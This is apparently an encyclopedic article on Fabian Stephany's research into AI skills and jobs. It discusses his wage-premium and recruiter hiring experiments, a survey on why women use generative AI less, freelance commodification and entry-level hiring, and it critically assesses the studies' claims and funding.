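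The AI premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms, from 15–20% to nearly 30%. Stephany and colleagues see this as consistent with small firms entering a market they had stayed out of. They also suggest that AI jobs may differ more from the usual job at a small firm than at a large one.

Like the salary data, the benefits data include only what employers chose to mention in their ads. A large company may offer parental leave to everyone but list it on its website instead of in each ad.

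### An experiment with data workers

AI models learn from data that people label, often for low pay. In a 2025 study, Stephany, Johann Laux and Alice Liefgreen ran an experiment that varied these workers' pay and instructions. Clear rules and higher pay both made the labels more accurate. Because the researchers set the pay and instructions themselves, they could attribute the improvement to those changes, which they could not do by comparing wages in job ads. Stephany later used the same method to study AI skills in hiring.

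## Hiring experiment, current posts and public views on AI and jobs, 2025 to 2026

Stephany's wage studies could not show that AI skills themselves improve job prospects, because people who have them may also differ in other ways. To avoid this problem, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, wrote CVs for fictional candidates, decided which ones would have AI skills, and asked recruiters whom they would interview.

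### How the experiment worked

The hiring experiment ran in August and September 2025 with 1,725 recruiters and human resources staff. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a job ad for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, on either a permanent or a six-month contract. Each participant then saw 15 pairs of CVs and had to choose one candidate from each. The study contains 22,195 of these choices, or about 13 per person.

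In most pairs, one candidate had AI skills and the other did not. The skills suited the job: AI-powered scheduling for office assistants, image generation for designers, and AI-assisted debugging for software engineers. Some candidates only listed the skills, while others also had a certificate from LinkedIn, a company or a university. To see whether AI skills could make up for a disadvantage, the researchers made some of these candidates about 60 years old instead of 32, or gave them a two-year associate's degree instead of a bachelor's.

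Of the recruiters, 921 were in the UK, 729 in the US and only 58 in Germany, and 17 gave no country. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about German hiring, although the abstract of the current version lists Germany alongside the UK and the US. The abstract of the first version mentioned only the UK and the US.

### What the recruiters chose

Two equally good candidates without AI skills would each have a 50% chance of an interview. AI skills raised a candidate's chance by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Across the three jobs, candidates with a university certificate had a 61% chance and those with a company certificate had a 62% chance, only slightly higher than candidates who just listed the skills.

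An entry like this on a CV is a *hiring signal*, which employers use to infer an ability they cannot see directly. In theory, a signal is more convincing if it is hard to get without the ability. The recruiters rewarded "prompt engineering" on a CV almost as much as a certificate, even though anyone can list the skill.

The gain was largest for software engineers, whose chance ranged from about 60% with self-reported skills to just over 70% with a LinkedIn certificate. For office assistants, the range was 55% to 60%. Designers gained almost nothing from listing AI skills without a certificate, though having one helped somewhat. Of the recruiters' written comments about designers that mentioned AI, 44% were negative about it, compared with under 25% for the other two jobs. One recruiter preferred a designer who "can do their job without needing to rely on AI".

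Without AI skills, a 60-year-old competing with a 32-year-old had about a 30% chance of being chosen as a designer, 35% as an office assistant and 38% as a software engineer. AI certificates raised the chance to roughly 50% for older office assistants and software engineers.

The study reports the effects for disadvantaged candidates as changes in log-odds. Converted into odds, they are easier to compare. A figure of 2.0 in the table means that AI skills doubled the odds of an interview:

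| Candidate | Skills listed only | LinkedIn certificate | Company certificate | University certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software engineer | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Older graphic designer | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Older office assistant | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Software engineer without a bachelor's | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Graphic designer without a bachelor's | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
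| Office assistant without a bachelor's | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The largest effect, an odds ratio of 2.8, is for office assistants without a bachelor's degree who had a university certificate. It would raise a candidate's chance from 35% to 60%. Stephany and colleagues conclude that for these candidates a university certificate clearly outweighs self-reported skills and partly substitutes for the missing degree. The first claim is doubtful because candidates who only listed their skills did nearly as well, at 2.5, and the difference between the two estimates (0.09 in log-odds) is smaller than the standard error of either (0.14). In all six rows, a LinkedIn certificate helped candidates less than listing the skills did.

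Recruiters who used AI at least weekly in their own work chose the software engineer with AI skills almost 75% of the time. Among those who used it monthly or less, candidates with AI skills had only a 50% to 55% chance of being chosen in all three jobs. Stephany and colleagues call this a "gatekeeper effect" and suggest that recruiters who don't use AI may undervalue it. But the researchers did not choose who used AI, so people who already liked the technology may have been more likely both to use it and to reward it. Two thirds of the sample used AI at least weekly, so the average gain would probably be smaller among recruiters who used it less.

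### Would it work in a real application?

Recruiters had to pick one candidate from each pair, so the experiment measures an advantage over a rival. It never paired two candidates who both had AI skills. If both had listed them, each would presumably have had a 50% chance of being picked. The advantage should therefore shrink as more applicants put AI skills on their CVs, although the experiment did not test this. Similarly, AI skills helped a 60-year-old catch up with a 32-year-old who had none, but they should help less against the many 32-year-olds who will also have them.

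Part of the gain may also come from the wording of the CVs, as some recruiters may have been responding to the promise of efficiency as much as to the AI skills. The job ad was for someone to "drive efficiency". In the sample CVs for an office assistant, the candidate with AI skills "uses AI tools to enhance productivity and automate routine tasks", while the rival's summary has no similar claim.

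The recruiters also did not have to work with anyone they chose. The closest comparison with real hiring is *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, for which Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 applications to real vacancies in the UK and randomly varied whether the CV included AI skills. Overall, AI skills did not improve the chance of an interview, though they helped in some fields, including marketing. The applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT, so employers may have become keener on AI skills since then.

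Another British experiment had a more positive result. Nick Drydakis sent the CVs of four economics students to more than 1,300 firms and found that education in AI improved their prospects, according to a summary by the labour economics institute IZA, *AI capital boosts employment prospects for economics graduates* (2024). Together, these studies make a gain in real hiring plausible, but they don't establish how large it is today. Repeating the 2021 experiment with current job ads would be the obvious next step.

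According to *Hire AI*, the Oxford Internet Institute's description of the project, certificates can help to offset "gender-related bias" and the disadvantage of changing careers. The experiment supports neither claim. Recruiters preferred women to equally qualified men whether or not the women had AI skills, so there was no bias against women to offset, and the design did not include career changers.

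### Funding and current posts

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the study. Stephany is one of its first fellows, and his Oxford Internet Institute profile lists research on AI skills and employability as part of the fellowship. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, so it has a commercial interest in what AI skills and LinkedIn certificates are worth. The published results show that those certificates performed poorly among disadvantaged candidates. Stephany and his colleagues also published the job ads, a sample pair of CVs and a codebook, so other researchers can check the design or repeat it.

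Stephany's main post is Departmental Research Lecturer in AI and Work at the OII, equivalent to assistant professor according to his official University of Oxford profile, *Dr Fabian Stephany*. He is also a Senior Research Fellow at the Institute for New Economic Thinking at the university's Oxford Martin School, and a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council for Human Capital Development. He remains affiliated with Bruegel and HIIG. At the OII he teaches research methods and supervises master's and doctoral students. He and his colleague Gemma Newlands won a university teaching award in 2024.

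### Why do fewer women use AI?

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), Stephany and Jedrzej Duszynski, also at the OII, examined why women use generative AI less than men do. Earlier research had mostly pointed to differences in skills, confidence and occupation. Stephany and Duszynski suspected that women's concern about AI's effects on society was part of the explanation.

They used two rounds of a British government survey, with 4,225 respondents in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. Among people who considered AI a risk to mental health, the gap between men and women was about 17 points.

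That sounds as if worry keeps women away from AI, but the 2024 figures in the appendix suggest otherwise:

| Respondents in 2024 | Women using AI weekly | Men using AI weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| Sees AI as a risk to mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% |
| Sees AI as a risk to the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| Sees AI as a risk to data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Sees AI as a risk to jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% |

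Women worried about mental health used AI about as much as other women. The gap between women and men with this worry was wide because the men used AI far more than other men. Women worried about the climate used it more than women in general. Only the figures for privacy and jobs fit the idea that concern deters women from using AI, and those differences are about 3 points.

The abstract reports a gap of more than 45 points among young, digitally fluent people with high concerns. In the results, however, this gap is among people of any age who worry about mental health and know a lot about AI. It is probably based on few people, since only 490 respondents in 2024 had the mental health concern. Chance may also have inflated it, because it is the largest gap among the many combinations the researchers compared.

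Because the survey did not follow the same individuals, Stephany and Duszynski also matched people from 2023 with similar people from 2024. Among women aged 18 to 35 who were more optimistic about AI's effect on society than their 2023 matches, 34% used AI, compared with 14% of the matches. For men the figures were 38% and 22%. Only the women's rise was statistically significant, though at 20 percentage points it was not much larger than the men's 16. Better knowledge of AI went with a bigger rise in use among men, from 19% to 46%, than among women, from 18% to 31%.

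They don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They think hesitation can be a reasonable response to real harms, so instead of advising women to worry less, they say governments and companies should reduce those harms through better privacy protection, transparency and accountability, and also offer training. There is a good case for those measures whatever explains the gender gap, but little evidence that they would close it.

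### Which workers gain?

Stephany often tells the public that workers can use AI to their advantage. In January 2026 he went on a podcast from Oxford Sparks (2026), the university's science outreach project, to discuss how AI skills can raise pay. A month later he spoke on the BBC about how AI can be what the Oxford Internet Institute called "an ally" in finding a new role.

In April 2026, Stephany gave a fuller and less optimistic account in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026), which divided online freelancers by what they sell. Some do narrow, repetitive tasks that a client can describe exactly and compare on price, such as translating a document or designing a basic logo. He called this work "commodified" and expected AI to replace much of it. Others combine skills. A legal translator, for example, knows legal terms and the risks of getting a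 phrase wrong, and can leave the routine part of the job to AI. Stephany expected these freelancers to do well.

This applies his earlier argument about complementary skills to generative AI, and some of the evidence he cited fits it. Demand for freelance writers fell by up to 30% after generative AI arrived, while contracts worth more than $1,000 increased on Upwork. He also wrote that freelancers with AI-related skills earn around 40% more than comparable freelancers without them. That is almost twice the average premium of 21% in his study with Teutloff.

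Other evidence from Upwork is harder to reconcile with his advice. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) measured how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predicted whether clients wanted them, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the fields most exposed to AI, skills and experience came to matter less and price more. So AI can turn an expert's work into a commodity, and becoming a better expert in such a field may not help. Stephany's advice to combine skills could still be right, but only for combinations that AI cannot yet match.

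In a lecture at the FutureWeek Forum, he said that ethical judgement, teamwork, self-efficiency and resilience become more important where AI jobs are common. His research with Mäkelä and Bone had found higher demand in American AI jobs for all of these except ethics.

### Entry-level jobs

Stephany considers freelancing platforms an early warning of how AI will affect office work. Junior staff in law firms, consultancies and marketing agencies spend much of their time summarising documents, drafting reports and preparing presentations, the kind of work freelancers have already lost to AI. He therefore expects AI to hit junior staff harder than senior staff.

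*How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, a 2026 evidence review by British Progress, describes research by Harvard economists on 65 million American workers. The economists found that at firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell 9% within six quarters, while senior employment did not change.

But the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home, and a firm may be reluctant to hire beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, and concluded that it is premature to blame AI for the fall in early-career hiring. Remote work was more closely linked to the fall, according to the University of Warwick's announcement of the study (2026).

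Stephany responded in a video to research on remote work and AI, apparently this study. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *AI is eroding junior roles… and commodification explains why*, he argued that the easier a person's work is to commodify, the more likely that person is to compete with AI. This is a plausible account of which tasks AI takes over, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because work that a manager can specify exactly is also easy to do from home. Both explanations therefore predict losses in many of the same jobs.

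British Progress also describes Bouke Klein Teeselink's analysis of 75 million UK employment spells, which covers workers beyond beginners. Eighteen months after ChatGPT came out, the firms most exposed to AI had cut total employment by 4.5%, with the largest effects in high-wage occupations.

The hiring experiment's results are less reassuring in a weak job market, whatever the cause. AI skills may move an applicant ahead of a rival, but they don't create another vacancy. If employers open fewer positions, learning AI can still be good advice for each job seeker even though job seekers as a whole have worse prospects.

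### What he wants employers and governments to do

Stephany and colleagues concluded from the hiring experiment that firms should standardise how they judge AI skills, so that an applicant's chances depend less on which recruiter reads the CV. They also called for public investment in AI training, especially for people in mid-career. In his April article, Stephany asked freelancing platforms to offer courses and certify what people learn. He cited evidence that such certificates help freelancers find work and earn more.

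The experiment supports teaching AI skills more than certifying them, since most certificates added little. If everybody starts listing AI skills, though, recruiters will need a way to tell who really has them, and a certificate from a demanding course might then be worth more than it was in 2025.

### The objection from more capable AI

All of this advice assumes that employers will still need a person to operate the AI. The office assistants in the experiment listed skills such as AI-powered scheduling and automated reporting. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, could do both without them. A skill that complements AI one year may be useless a few years later because AI can replace the person who has it.

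In June 2026 a journalist wrote in the German weekly *Die ZEIT* that an AI agent built from the journalist's own data phones restaurants, chats with colleagues and conducts interviews, and does so better than the journalist. The OII lists the article on Stephany's profile.

Stephany comes closest to a reply in the premise of his SkillScale project, which is that digital technology tends to automate "specific tasks rather than entire occupations", as the Oxford Internet Institute puts it. Most occupations therefore change, and new ones appear. In his April article, he added that clients will still pay for expertise, judgement and trust.

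Earlier technologies are a weak guide to AI's effect on jobs, because each could do only a limited range of tasks. Stephany's April article also describes AI as good at patterns, templates and predictable instructions. By late 2026 that description was too narrow, because agents could complete long programming tasks with little help. The experts he and Lorenz surveyed in 2017 made a similar mistake about software developers.

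Expertise looks the least secure of the three things Stephany expects clients to keep paying for. Trust may last longer, because it does not depend only on who does the better work. A client who needs a contract translated may want a person to be responsible for the mistakes, even if an AI would make fewer. It is unclear how many jobs this would protect, since one translator can take responsibility for many translations.
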